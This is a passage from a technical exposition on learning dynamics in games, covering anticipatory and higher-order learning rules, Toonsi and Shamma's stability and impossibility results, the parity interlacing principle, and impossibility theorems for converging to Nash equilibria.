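Other kinds of memory can make learning less stable. Toonsi and Shamma cite a rule by Laraki and Mertikopoulos in which a player keeps a running total of payoffs, as in replicator dynamics, and a running total of that total. Near a completely mixed equilibrium, the eigenvalues of this rule are the square roots of the eigenvalues of replicator dynamics. In Jordan's game, the eigenvalue 0.25 + 0.43i becomes 0.61 + 0.35i, so play spirals outward more than twice as fast. The rule's eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts in any game, because every nonzero number has a square root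 whose real part is zero or positive.

Forecasting entered the theory some time before the 2003 theorem. Selten (1991), in *Anticipatory Learning in Two-Person Games*, studied two large populations whose members know both players' payoff tables. They work out how the other population is about to adjust, and respond to the adjusted strategy. In the notation used here, let a and b be the couplings of players 1 and 2. Player 1 expects player 2's deviation to change at rate b·y₁, and so responds to y₂ + γb·y₁. The equations become

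dy₁/dt = a·y₂ + γab·y₁, dy₂/dt = b·y₁ + γab·y₂.

Each player's own deviation now affects that player's motion, which never happens under gradient play. Because ab is −1 in matching pennies, the new term pulls both players back to the equilibrium, but in the market game ab is 1 and it pushes them away. Selten's results for small adjustment speeds agree with this. Two-action games without pure equilibria pass the stability test, as do zero-sum games.

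To calculate b·y₁, player 1 needs to know the other player's payoffs, so Selten's rule is not uncoupled. But an uncoupled player can get much the same information by observing play. In *Dynamic fictitious play, dynamic gradient play, and distributed convergence to Nash equilibria*, Shamma and Arslan (2005) let players respond to how fast their opponents' actions are changing, without access to their opponents' payoffs. Their simulations converged in Jordan's game and in Shapley's older game, where fictitious play cycles. In Jordan's game, a firm's payoff depends only on its rival's strategy, so forecasting that strategy amounts to forecasting the payoff.

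### Why it works in the ring and fails in the pair

Near a mixed equilibrium, gradient play splits into separate modes, each with its own eigenvalue a. Let w be the size of the deviation along one mode, so that gradient play gives dw/dt = aw. If all players use the anticipatory rule with the same λ and γ, the mode obeys

dw/dt = aw + γλ(aw − z), dz/dt = λ(aw − z).

Look for a solution in which w and z both change as e^(st). The second equation gives z = λaw/(s + λ), and substituting this into the first gives

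s² + (λ − a − aγλ)s − aλ = 0.

Each eigenvalue of gradient play therefore produces two new ones. The table shows the results for λ = 5 and γ = 1.

| Game | Gradient play | Anticipatory rule |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan's game | −1 | −0.48, −10.52 |
| | 0.5 ± 0.87i | −0.76 ± 0.78i, −1.24 ± 4.42i |
| Matching pennies | ±i | −0.55 ± 0.44i, −4.45 ± 5.56i |
| Market game | −1 | −0.48, −10.52 |
| | 1 | 2.79, −1.79 |

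In Jordan's game, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, so play that starts close enough to the mixed equilibrium returns to it. In the market game, one eigenvalue is still positive for every choice of λ and γ. When a = 1, the two solutions of the quadratic multiply to −λ, so they are real and have opposite signs. The positive solution is always above 1, so forecasting makes the firms separate faster than they would under gradient play.

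Forecasting helps when play is rotating. In matching pennies at (0.6, 0.5), the matcher is indifferent and would stand still under gradient play, while the mismatcher is moving towards tails. A matcher who forecasts this starts moving back from 0.6 at once, which shortens the distance to the equilibrium. In the market game at (0.51, 0.49), by contrast, firm 1 forecasts that firm 2 will lean further towards South, which gives firm 1 a reason to move faster towards North. Firm 2 makes the corresponding forecast about firm 1, so each firm moves faster in the direction the other expects.

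Jordan's game lies between these cases, since its deviations rotate and grow at once. How far ahead the firms should look depends on the balance between the two. Write a as a number of size r at an angle θ from the positive real axis, with θ at most 90°. When λ is very large, the two solutions of the quadratic are close to a/(1 − γa) and −λ(1 − γa). Both have negative real parts if

cos θ / r < γ < 1/(r cos θ).

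For Jordan's game, r is 1 and θ is 60°, so γ must be between 0.5 and 2. A smaller γ corrects too little, and a larger one makes the firms overreact to each other's movements. With λ = 5, the range shrinks to between 0.54 and 1.56, and when λ is 8/3 or less, the estimate of the trend lags too much for any γ to work. For matching pennies, θ is 90°, and any positive γ works if λ is large enough. For the market game, θ is zero, and no γ works.

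The formula also covers longer rings. If the couplings have size 1 and there is no pure equilibrium, the growing mode with the smallest angle has θ = 180°/n, where n is the number of players. For stability, γ must be between 0.81 and 1.24 with five players, and between 0.90 and 1.11 with seven. The range narrows as the ring grows, but it always includes γ = 1. Rings with pure equilibria have a positive real eigenvalue, so the anticipatory rule never stabilises their mixed equilibrium.

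Shamma and Arslan prove that players who can measure the rate of change exactly can always converge to Nash equilibrium, whereas approximate measurements give convergence only in some cases. In the market game, under an exact forecast, the gap D between the firms follows dD/dt = D + γ·dD/dt, so with γ = 2, D shrinks at rate 1. But each firm's speed then depends on the other firm's speed at the same instant. If the firms estimate the trend with even a short delay, such as λ = 50, the eigenvalues are −0.96 and about 52. The first is close to the ideal value of −1, but the second makes the firms separate almost immediately.

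### Stabilising any isolated mixed equilibrium

The anticipatory rule has only two adjustable parameters. In 2023 Toonsi and Shamma proved that a richer higher-order rule can make any isolated, completely mixed equilibrium locally stable in games where each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from pairwise interactions. Their 2025 paper, revised in May 2026, extends the theorem to all finite games. The equilibrium must be regular, meaning that the matrix of gradient play does not have 0 as an eigenvalue, and this condition holds in almost all games.

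In their construction, a player first compares the current payoffs with a running average of past payoffs. The difference, call it d, vanishes when payoffs are constant. The player then feeds it into a list of memory variables ξ, and computes the correction from the result:

dξ/dt = Eξ + Fd, φ = Gξ + Hd.

Here E, F, G and H are tables of constants, which may differ from player to player. The theorem guarantees that some choice of constants works.

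The proof treats learning as a problem in decentralised control, where several controllers steady one large system, such as a power grid, without communicating. Each controller takes its own measurements and adjusts its own machine. Here, the system to be steadied is the ordinary learning rule running in the game. Player i acts as a controller who observes changes in their own payoffs and adjusts the correction φᵢ. Because learning must be uncoupled, no player may observe changes in another's payoffs.

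Davison and Chang published an exact test for when such controllers can stabilise a system. Roughly, a system fails if the controllers can be split into two groups so that one group cannot influence some non-decaying mode and the other cannot detect it. Toonsi and Shamma show that learning in games always passes. Every player can push their own strategy in any direction, and because the matrix has no zero eigenvalue, any small deviation from equilibrium changes somebody's payoffs.

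In their 2025 paper, Toonsi and Shamma start from replicator dynamics, then show that some or all players may use gradient play instead. More generally, the ordinary rule must have the equilibrium as a rest point, and its linear approximation must meet two further conditions.

The same constants also work in all games close enough to the original, even though the equilibrium moves. A higher-order rule can therefore meet Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 requirement that a rule succeed throughout a neighbourhood of Jordan's game, if the neighbourhood is small enough. Their impossibility theorem relies on learning being uncoupled and the state consisting only of current strategies.

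Sometimes only one firm needs to forecast for play to converge. Toonsi and Shamma simulated Jordan's game with firm 1 using a close relative of the anticipatory rule, with λ = 50 and γ = 5, while the other two firms followed gradient play, and all three converged to the mixed equilibrium. The return is slow because the linear equations have a mode that shrinks at a rate of only about 0.09, compared with 0.48 when all three firms forecast with λ = 5 and γ = 1.

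This holds whenever every growing mode involves every player. In the ring, the growing spiral moves all three firms by equal amounts, so firm 1 can detect and counteract it. If six firms formed two separate rings, a forecaster in one could not affect the other.

Toonsi and Shamma also tested whether the same rule would still converge when they changed the game. It did when they added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.5 to the payoffs. They then gave firms a small payoff for sharing a market with their rivals, which weakens the couplings. The rule still converged when the couplings weakened to about −0.61, −0.86 and −0.86, but not when they weakened to about −0.12, −0.57 and −0.25.

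Toonsi and Shamma do not offer the rules as a description of how people learn or as a recommended way to compute equilibria. The theorem also does not show players how to choose the constants, which is the most serious of these limitations for the theory of learning.

Players might still find suitable constants by trial and error, but they could not calculate them. The range for γ in Jordan's game came from the eigenvalues of the whole game, which depend on all three firms' payoffs. A firm that sees only its own payoffs does not know whether it belongs to a ring or how strongly the other firms respond. The rule is formally uncoupled, but someone who knew the game had to choose its constants.

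### When the memory itself must be unstable

The theorem covers the market game, so some higher-order rule must stabilise its mixed equilibrium, though the anticipatory rule fails there for every λ and γ. A higher-order rule is *internally stable* if its extra variables settle down when the payoffs fed to it are constant. The anticipatory rule is internally stable, since z approaches any constant payoff at rate λ. Toonsi and Shamma prove that no internally stable rule of their kind can stabilise the mixed equilibrium of a two-player, two-action game in which both couplings have the same sign. The market game is of this type, so any rule of their kind that stabilises its mixed equilibrium has the defect of not being internally stable.

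A short argument shows why. Feed a player a payoff advantage that grows as e^(st), and let K(s) be the factor by which the correction multiplies it. For the anticipatory rule, K(s) = 1 + γλs/(s + λ). For any internally stable rule in this class, K(0) = 1, because the correction vanishes when payoffs are constant, and K(s) is finite for every positive s. If the players' couplings are a and b, the pair has a mode that grows at rate s whenever

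s² = ab·K₁(s)·K₂(s).

At s = 0 the left side is 0 and the right side is ab, which is positive when the couplings have the same sign. When s is very large, the left side is larger, because K₁ and K₂ stay bounded. Both sides are continuous in s, so they are equal at some positive s. The deviation that grows at this rate drives the players apart. If ab is negative, as in matching pennies, the right side is already smaller at s = 0, so the two sides need not be equal at any positive s.

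The two sides can switch order without meeting only if K₁ or K₂ becomes infinite at some positive s. This happens when one of a player's memory variables grows exponentially without any input.

The general version of this result is the *parity interlacing principle* from control theory, which Youla, Bongiorno and Lu published in 1974. In a learning problem, the correction has no effect on a constant deviation, because constant payoffs produce no signal, or on one that grows infinitely fast, because strategies cannot jump. An internally stable controller can succeed only if the number of positive real eigenvalues between these two extremes is even. The market game has one, so no such controller can succeed there. Jordan's game and matching pennies have none, so they meet this condition.

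The same is true of the zero-sum games that Toonsi and Shamma consider, including those on networks. Under gradient play, all eigenvalues at these games' completely mixed equilibria have zero real part, so internally stable rules are enough.

With more than two actions, a game can have pure equilibria and still pass the test. Toonsi and Shamma give a coordination game with three actions and seven equilibria, three of them pure. At its completely mixed equilibrium, the eigenvalues of gradient play are ±1.17 ± 0.20i, so none is real. The anticipatory rule can stabilise this equilibrium, but only if play starts in a small region around it. By the formula for the range of γ, even players who estimate the trend very accurately must look between 0.83 and 0.85 units ahead. The pure equilibria remain locally stable under internally stable versions of gradient play, at least when payoffs come from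 pairwise interactions, so players who start elsewhere may well end up at one of them.

### Games without pure equilibria

In 2023 Toonsi and Shamma asked whether a game whose only equilibrium is mixed could also require an internally unstable learning rule. If the game only has to lack pure equilibria, and its mixed equilibrium need not be unique, the answer is yes. A game in their 2025 paper provides an example, although they use it for another purpose.

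Two players each choose one of two places and one side of a coin. If they go to different places, both earn 0. If they meet, the first player earns 1 when the coins match, and the second earns 1 when they differ. There is no pure equilibrium, because one player can always gain by changing their choice. The choice of place is a coordination problem. If both players choose one place slightly more often than the other, each gains by choosing it even more often. At the equilibrium where all four actions have equal probability, this gives gradient play exactly one positive real eigenvalue, so any rule that stabilises that equilibrium must be internally unstable.

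This game has two other equilibria, in which the players always meet at one of the places and toss fair coins there. A standard result on the index of equilibria gives each equilibrium of almost any game a sign, +1 or −1, and these signs add up to 1. A completely mixed equilibrium has the sign +1 if it has an even number of positive real eigenvalues under gradient play, and −1 if it has an odd number. In the market game, for example, each pure equilibrium has the sign +1 and the mixed one has −1. If a completely mixed equilibrium is the only one, its sign must be +1, so it has an even number of these eigenvalues and the obstacle described above does not arise.

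That does not fully settle the original question, because this form of the parity test applies to a single controller who can read every instrument. For separate controllers, the test must also hold between additional pairs of growth rates, and a game with a single equilibrium might conceivably fail it for those pairs.

### What goes wrong with an unstable rule

Toonsi and Shamma illustrate the defect with the coordination game obtained by renaming one firm's actions in the market game. Both players use replicator dynamics with a correction. Player 2's correction is an ordinary forecast, but player 1's memory variable follows dz/dt = −(p − z), so it moves away from the payoffs instead of tracking them. With these rules, the mixed equilibrium is locally stable, and play that started at 0.75 for both players converged to 1/2.

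Suppose player 1 is taken out of the game and given constant payoffs of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. With the numbers Toonsi and Shamma chose, player 1 responds at time t as if the first action paid 20e^t − 1 less than the second. From any mixed starting point, player 1 ends up choosing the worse action with certainty. A gradient-play example in Toonsi and Shamma's 2023 paper has the same outcome.

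If both players follow their payoffs, they drift away from the mixed equilibrium, so one of them has to move against their own incentives to bring them back. The rule works in the game because it makes player 1 do this, but player 1 does the same even when there is no opponent.

### Is this natural learning?

Toonsi and Shamma propose a minimum standard that excludes such rules. A rule has the *asymptotic best response* property if, whenever the payoffs p(t) approach a constant vector p̄, the player's expected payoff x(t)·p(t) approaches the largest entry of p̄. That is, if the payoffs settle, the player eventually does as well as possible against them. The property does not restrict the player's strategy if all actions have the same limiting payoff. Replicator dynamics, gradient play and fictitious play all have the property. A higher-order version inherits it if the memory is linear and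 internally stable, because the correction then decays to zero and the ordinary rule responds to the true payoffs.

The property is quite a weak test of whether a learning rule is natural. It constrains behaviour only in the limit, so a player could ignore payoffs for a very long time and still satisfy it. It also doesn't require the constants in E, F, G and H to mean anything to the player who uses them.

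It is too strict in another respect. Smooth fictitious play fails to meet it because its players keep making mistakes even when payoffs never change. Few people would call that unnatural, and subjects in the laboratory experiments made mistakes too.

The 2023 paper lists other possible standards, including having no regret in the long run, which gradient play fails to meet. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?* (Abdelraouf and Shamma, 2026) considers a player with two actions, one with a payoff of sin t and the other with a constant payoff of 0.5. Gradient play averages about 0.467, less than the 0.5 the player would get by always choosing the constant action, while replicator dynamics does better.

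Abdelraouf and Shamma also give the best argument that forecasts are natural. They prove that, in the long run, anticipatory replicator dynamics earns at least as much on average as standard replicator dynamics against every stream of payoffs. For instance, when two actions have payoffs sin t and −sin t, standard replicator dynamics earns an average of 0 because it responds to each swing too late to profit, and forecasting makes the response earlier. A player therefore has a reason to forecast apart from reaching equilibrium.

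However, the guarantee holds for a given stream of payoffs, and in a game that stream changes when the players change their rules. In Jordan's game, firms that all use standard replicator dynamics approach the six-step cycle, where they earn a total of nearly 2. If they all forecast instead, with suitable λ and γ, play that starts near the mixed equilibrium returns to it, and they earn a total of 1.5. The firms are then jointly worse off, even though each firm's forecasting is sensible against whatever payoffs it faces.

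### Learning from realised payoffs

The players considered so far know the current expected payoff of every action. The 2025 paper by Toonsi and Shamma also covers players who see only the payoff of the action they just took and know nothing else about the game, not even their own payoff table.

In the basic version, without memory, the player raises the probability of the action just taken in proportion to what it earned:

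x(t + 1) = x(t) + (δ·r/(t + 1))·(e − x(t)).

Here r is the payoff, which must be positive, e is the strategy that takes the same action with certainty, and δ is a small constant. On average, this update moves the strategy in the direction of replicator dynamics. The player also keeps every action's probability above a small minimum to continue experimenting.

The higher-order version needs an estimate of the whole payoff vector. The player divides the payoff received by the probability of the action taken, and assigns 0 to the other actions. If a firm enters North with probability 0.25 and earns 1 there, its estimate for North is 4 in a quarter of rounds and 0 in the rest, which has the correct mean of 1. These estimates are very noisy, but the steps shrink as 1/t, so the noise averages out and play comes to follow the differential equation.

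If a higher-order replicator rule is internally unstable, its memory could grow without bound. Toonsi and Shamma prevent this by adding a pull towards zero, which is negligible near equilibrium and strong far from it, and random shocks that let the memory return. They prove that if the original rule makes a completely mixed equilibrium locally stable, the players' strategies under the modified rule converge to it with positive probability.

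Convergence is guaranteed only with positive probability because the stability is local. Play has to come close to the equilibrium and then stay there, and in a game like the market game it may settle at a pure equilibrium instead. Convergence would be certain if the equilibrium attracted solutions of the differential equation from every starting point. The random searches of Hart and Mas-Colell and of Foster and Young also rely on memory, but the same instructions work in broad classes of games, whereas the constants here suit one game and those close to it.

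The shrinking steps also make learning extremely slow. After t rounds, only about δ·ln t units of time have passed in the differential equation. If δ is 0.1 and deviations halve every 1.5 units of time, the number of rounds played must grow by a factor of e^15, or about three million, for each halving.

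## A game against every fixed learning rule

A higher-order rule can hold players at the mixed equilibrium of Jordan's game, but only with constants that suit that game. Players who do not know which game they are in would need constants that work in all of them. Even if every rule fails in some game, each game may still have a rule that works there, so the claim that there is a single game in which every rule fails is much stronger.

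Toonsi and Shamma's existence theorem shows that for each regular completely mixed equilibrium, some higher-order learning rule makes it locally stable. So no such equilibrium is unstable under every higher-order rule. At most, each higher-order rule fails in some game, and that game depends on the rule.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that every smooth, uncoupled, standard-order rule fails in at least one game in every neighbourhood of Jordan's game. The game can depend on the rule, so the theorem is weaker than Toonsi and Shamma's description of it as the construction of a game in which no uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium. In Jordan's game itself, the uncoupled rule dxᵢ/dt = 1/2 − xᵢ does lead to equilibrium. That game alone is enough only for a narrower class, the rules that respond only to current payoffs and do not change a player's strategy when all of that player's actions have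 the same payoff.

If a learning rule with memory makes a game's equilibrium exponentially stable, the same constants also work in nearby games, so any game in which the rule fails must lie some distance away. Toonsi and Shamma found that they could reach such a game by changing either the size of one player's payoffs or who affects whom.

### Raising one firm's stakes

Suppose all of firm 1's payoffs in Jordan's game are multiplied by a positive number μ. With μ = 2, for example, firm 1 earns 2 instead of 1 whenever it avoids its rival, in either market. Its coupling changes from −1 to −μ, but its best replies and the equilibrium stay the same, as with the eightfold payoffs earlier.

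Under gradient play, scaling the stakes by μ changes the speed of the outward spiral but not its growth per turn. A rule with memory is more sensitive to μ because it extrapolates a fixed time ahead, and how far play moves in that time depends on the stakes. Toonsi and Shamma prove that if a linear higher-order version of gradient play makes the equilibrium of Jordan's game exponentially stable, the same rule makes it unstable for some other μ. They give two proofs, one with a very small μ and one with a very large μ.

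Both proofs start from the equation for the eigenvalues. As before, let Kᵢ(s) be the factor by which firm i's rule multiplies a payoff advantage that grows as e^(st). Without memory every Kᵢ is 1. The eigenvalues s of the whole system solve

s³ = −μ·K₁(s)·K₂(s)·K₃(s).

Suppose first that μ is close to zero. Three of the solutions are then also close to zero, so they describe very slow changes. Memory has time to adjust to slow changes, so the correction nearly vanishes and each Kᵢ is close to 1. The equation becomes s³ ≈ −μ, as under gradient play, and its solutions lie at angles of 60°, 180° and 300° from the positive real axis. As μ rises from zero, three eigenvalues therefore leave the origin in these directions, and the ones at 60° and 300° have positive real parts. A rule whose memory puts additional eigenvalues at the origin also produces at least one with a positive real part, because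 four or more evenly spaced directions cannot all point to the left.

Now let μ be very large. Some eigenvalues are then very large as well, and they describe very fast changes. Memory has no time to respond to these, so each Kᵢ(s) is close to a constant, and s³ is approximately −μ times the product of three constants. Three eigenvalues run off to infinity at angles 120° apart, and at least one of them goes to the right. (If one of the constants is zero, more than three run off, with the same result.)

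Both failures occur because the firms end up with something like gradient play, which spirals outward. When the stakes are tiny, payoffs hardly change over the time a firm looks ahead, so its forecast adds almost nothing. When the stakes are huge, payoffs have already reversed direction by the time the firm has estimated their trend. A cap on payoffs would not rescue the rule, because the proof with small μ makes the rule fail in a game with smaller payoffs than Jordan's.

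### A worked example

Toonsi and Shamma simulate three firms that all use one such rule. They report that the equilibrium is unstable when μ is below about 0.113 or above about 3, and they show play leaving it at μ = 0.1 and μ = 5. Their rule has two memory variables per firm, but with the constants they chose, it turns payoffs into corrections exactly as the anticipatory rule does with λ = 5 and γ = 1. The thresholds are therefore easy to calculate.

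For the anticipatory rule with these constants, each eigenvalue a of gradient play gives two new eigenvalues, the solutions of

s² + (5 − 6a)s − 5a = 0.

The dangerous a lies at 60° and has size r, the cube root of μ. At a threshold, s crosses from the left half of the complex plane to the right, so it equals iω for some real ω. Solving for a gives

a = iω(iω + 5)/(6iω + 5),

and this number lies at 60° when 0.24ω² − 1.732ω + 1 = 0. The solutions are ω = 0.63 and ω = 6.58, for which a has size 0.508 and 1.367. Cubing these sizes gives μ = 0.13 and μ = 2.55, not far from the figures that Toonsi and Shamma took from a plot. Between the two values the equilibrium is stable.

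| μ | Largest real part of the eigenvalues | Deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | double about every 22 units of time |
| 1 | −0.48 | halve about every 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.05 | double about every 0.7 |

Only the product of the three couplings matters, so multiplying every player's payoffs by m has the same effect as setting μ = m³. The equilibrium is stable only if m is between 0.51 and 1.37, and doubling all the payoffs therefore destroys stability. Replicator dynamics has couplings half the size of those under gradient play, so with the same λ and γ its anticipatory version is stable for μ between about 1.05 and 20.4. The equilibrium is unstable under this version in Jordan's game, where μ = 1 is just below the stable range.

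Each of these games still has a learning rule that returns firms to equilibrium, but they would need to know μ to choose it. If μ is 8, firms that use λ = 10 and γ = 0.5 return to equilibrium just as they do in Jordan's game with λ = 5 and γ = 1, only twice as fast.

### Could a player normalise the payoffs?

An economist would object that payoffs are utilities, whose unit and zero point are arbitrary. Multiplying firm 1's payoffs by 5 is like recording its profits in another currency, and a sensible rule should behave the same way after the change. Toonsi and Shamma acknowledge that all versions of the game are strategically equivalent, and they list similar behaviour in equivalent games as a possible requirement for natural learning. The rules in their proposition do not meet this requirement.

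The proposition covers gradient play with linear memory and constants fixed before the game, but not a firm that knows its own payoff table and rescales it. Such a firm can calculate how strongly the payoff gap between its two actions responds to its rival, then divide its payoffs by the number that makes its coupling −1. The rule remains uncoupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense because it uses only the firm's own payoffs. If all three firms do this and forecast with λ = 5 and γ = 1, the eigenvalues do not depend on the stakes. The mixed equilibrium is then locally stable in every three-firm ring where each firm wants to mismatch its rival, including the uneven games that Hart and Mas-Colell used and the version by Kleinberg and colleagues with a payoff of 7.

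Normalising is harder for a firm that sees only current payoffs. In the rescaled ring, the payoffs of firm 1's two actions add up to μ, so the firm could divide by their sum. This corrects for the unit in which payoffs are measured, but not for a constant added to all of them. If every payoff in Jordan's game rises by 1, firms earn 2 or 1 instead of 1 or 0, and dividing by the new sum of 3 shrinks each coupling to −1/3. The product of the couplings is then −1/27, as with μ = 0.037, and the equilibrium is unstable.

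If the firm used only the difference between the two payoffs, the zero point would no longer matter, but the firm would have no measure of scale. A small deviation when the stakes are high can produce the same difference as a larger deviation when they are low. The firm could remember the largest difference it has seen, but that number depends on where play started as well as on the stakes.

### Rewiring four players

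Knowing one's own payoff table does not help against the second construction. Toonsi and Shamma (2025) connect the same four players in a ring in one game and in two separate pairs in another, without changing anyone's table. In the following version, each player has two actions, and everyone except player 3 wants to mismatch.

| Player | Wants to | Rival in the ring | Rival in the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
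| 1 | mismatch | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | mismatch | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | match | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | mismatch | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only for players 1 and 3, who swap rivals. In both games, every player chooses each of their two actions with equal probability at the completely mixed equilibrium.

Under gradient play, the eigenvalues in the ring are the fourth roots of the product of the couplings. With three mismatchers the product is −1, so the eigenvalues are ±0.71 ± 0.71i, and none is real. In the pairs, players 1 and 4 play the market game, with eigenvalues 1 and −1, and players 2 and 3 play matching pennies, with eigenvalues i and −i. The pairs therefore have exactly one positive real eigenvalue.

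If everyone uses the anticipatory rule with λ = 20 and γ = 1, deviations in the ring die out at a rate of about 0.5. In the pairs, the same rule has an eigenvalue of 5, and the strategies of players 1 and 4 quickly move apart. This is expected, since the anticipatory rule fails in the market game with any constants. Some internally unstable rules do hold two players at the mixed equilibrium of the market game, but Toonsi and Shamma prove that no rule, including these, can make the mixed equilibrium exponentially stable in both the ring and the pairs.

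The theorem requires the rule to be smooth near the equilibrium. The rule must also be at rest at the completely mixed equilibrium of every game close to either of the two games, with a single resting value for its memory. The four players may use different rules. The memory can be nonlinear, and it need not enter as a correction added to the payoffs.

Each player must have the same even number of actions, and both games must have an isolated completely mixed equilibrium. Players 2 and 4 must use the same mixture in these equilibria, so that swapping rivals leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Small changes to one player's payoffs must also be able to move the rival's equilibrium mixture in any direction.

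The proof compares the signs of two determinants. The linear approximation in each game is a matrix with a column for each player's deviation and further columns for the memories. The steps for two actions are as follows.

1. The rule is at rest at the equilibria of all nearby games, so by the argument of the 2003 theorem a player's own deviation has no direct effect on that player's motion.
2. The column for player 2's deviation therefore contains only the responses of the player who has player 2 as a rival. That is player 1 in the ring and player 3 in the pairs. For player 4's deviation it is the other way round.
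3. Rewiring the players thus swaps these two columns and leaves the rest of the matrix alone. Swapping two columns of a matrix changes the sign of its determinant.
4. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. If all of them have negative real parts, each complex pair contributes a positive factor and each real eigenvalue a negative one. The sign then depends only on the number of eigenvalues, which is the same in both games.

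The two determinants have opposite signs, so at most one of the equilibria can be stable. In the example without memory, the product of the eigenvalues is 1 in the ring and −1 in the pairs. Memory changes the eigenvalues, but it cannot give the determinants the same sign. At the equilibrium whose determinant has the wrong sign for stability, at least one eigenvalue is real and positive, so some deviation grows without oscillating.

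With more than two actions, each player's deviation takes up one column fewer than there are actions. If the number of actions is even, the number of swaps is odd, so the sign still changes. With three actions, the sign does not change and the argument is inconclusive.

In Toonsi and Shamma's example, each player has four actions and chooses them equally often at the equilibrium. A version of anticipatory replicator dynamics can reach this equilibrium in the ring but not in the pairs. It fails in the pairs because players 2 and 3 are left with the game about two places and a coin from the previous section. That game's completely mixed equilibrium has one positive real eigenvalue.

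Normalising would not get round this theorem, because each player has the same payoff table in both games and the proof still works if each rule depends on the player's own table. A player who knew whose choices affected their payoffs would be better off. Hart and Mas-Colell's definition of an uncoupled rule allows for this knowledge, since a payoff function depends on everybody's actions. Players 1 and 3 could then use different constants in the two networks. In this respect the theorem covers fewer rules than their 2003 theorem, because it applies to players who respond to payoffs without knowing whose choices affect those payoffs.

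Players might also adjust their constants while they play, switching to new ones whenever play fails to settle. The constants would then be part of the memory. Many values of the constants could fit the same equilibrium, so the memory would have no single resting value and the theorem would not apply. The theorem does not apply to random searches such as regret testing for a similar reason, but their waiting times are very long.

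### A game in which every memoryless rule fails

A theorem of the stronger kind also exists, giving a single game in which every rule fails. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, consider any rule that moves the players continuously and deterministically, with the next step depending only on their current strategies. The rule need not be uncoupled, so players may know one another's payoffs and even act under a common plan.

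The game has two players with three actions each. It comes from Kohlberg and Mertens, who published it in 1986.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six combinations of pure actions are equilibria, and they form a circuit: Top–Left, Top–Right, Middle–Right, Middle–Centre, Bottom–Centre, Bottom–Left and back to Top–Left. At each step, one player switches between two actions that give that player the same payoff, and every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium. Together these equilibria form a closed loop, and the game has no others. The loop resembles the six-step cycle of Jordan's game, except that here no player ever gains by switching.

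The proof relies on the loop having a hole, while the set of all strategies is a solid body without one. If a rule drew all play towards the loop and kept it there, it would press the whole body into an arbitrarily thin tube around the loop. A continuous rule cannot do this, because the body would have to tear. Some starting points are therefore not drawn to the loop. The longer preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), also shows that if the rule can be run backwards in time as well as forwards, the set of these points contains a resting point that is not an equilibrium.

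According to the preprint's abstract, there are games in which every rule has some starting points that do not lead to a Nash equilibrium. That claim is too strong without a definition of convergence, and the theorem's definition is demanding. A state is *chain recurrent* if play that starts there can return to it with arbitrarily small errors along the way. Resting points and cycles are always chain recurrent. For a rule to converge, Milionis and colleagues require its chain recurrent states to be exactly the Nash equilibria.

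This excludes, for example, a rule under which the players always head straight for Top–Left, slowing down and stopping wherever they meet an equilibrium. Every path under this rule ends at an equilibrium. But if the players rest at Middle–Centre, on the opposite side of the loop, a tiny error can push them off it, and they then travel across the middle of the strategy space to Top–Left. Since every point of the loop is a resting point, further tiny errors can carry them step by step round the loop back to Middle–Centre. The states they cross in the middle are therefore chain recurrent without being equilibria.

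Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom worked on the original theorem, make the qualification explicit in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. They distinguish several definitions of convergence. If every path only has to end at an equilibrium, a rule that chooses one equilibrium and goes straight to it works for every game. This rule even has a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that falls along every path, namely the distance to the chosen equilibrium. The impossibility theorem also requires that all equilibria be resting points and that the Lyapunov function have the same value at any two equilibria that are connected to each other. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, this means one value for the whole loop.

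The game is also *degenerate*. It has a continuum of equilibria because certain payoffs are equal, and almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the loop into a finite number of points. Degenerate games make up a set of measure zero. Milionis and colleagues show that every non-degenerate game has a rule that meets their strict definition. The players head for one chosen equilibrium at a speed proportional to the total amount they could gain by switching to best replies, so they also stand still at all the others. The market game and Jordan's game are non-degenerate, so this impossibility theorem does not apply to them.

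### Approximate equilibria

The theorem extends to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies, and it does so on a larger set of games. Around the Kohlberg–Mertens loop, the approximate equilibria form a thick ring. Milionis and colleagues calculated that, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the ring still has a hole when ε is 0.09 and the hole closes somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12. For smaller values of ε, games with slightly different payoffs also have a ring with a hole. The set of games in which every rule fails therefore has positive measure, so a game with randomly drawn payoffs has some chance of belonging to it.

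Approximate equilibria seem harder to reach than exact ones, which can be reached in almost all of these games, because of how convergence is defined. The definition requires every approximate equilibrium to be chain recurrent, so play must be able to persist anywhere on the ring. Players who would be satisfied with any approximate equilibrium could again go straight to one. The result excludes rules under which all approximate equilibria persist and nothing else does, a stronger requirement than most people would place on learning.

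### From topology to computation

Going straight to an equilibrium requires finding it first. For games in general, no algorithm can do this efficiently unless P = PPAD, which would mean that every search problem in the class PPAD has an efficient algorithm. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether a convergent rule can be *locally tractable*, meaning that players can calculate each step efficiently from their current strategies, even if the number of steps may be enormous.

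They study two kinds of convergent rule. The first moves straight toward one equilibrium, and computing even one of its steps is as hard as finding that equilibrium. At any point other than the target, the rule's direction defines a line that contains the equilibrium. For two players, the equilibrium conditions along a line become quadratic inequalities in a single variable, which are easy to solve. One step of the rule is therefore enough to find the equilibrium, so an efficient rule of this kind for all games would imply P = PPAD.

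The second kind uses the fact that a non-degenerate game has an odd number of equilibria. The rule cuts the strategy space into slabs, with parallel cuts through every second equilibrium. Players on a cut go to the equilibrium on it, and players between two cuts go to the equilibrium inside their slab, with a gradual transition near the cuts. In the market game, the mixed equilibrium lies halfway between the two pure ones, so the single cut always passes through it. If the cut is the line where both firms are equally likely to enter North, firms on the line go to the mixed equilibrium and all others go to one of the pure equilibria, as under gradient play.

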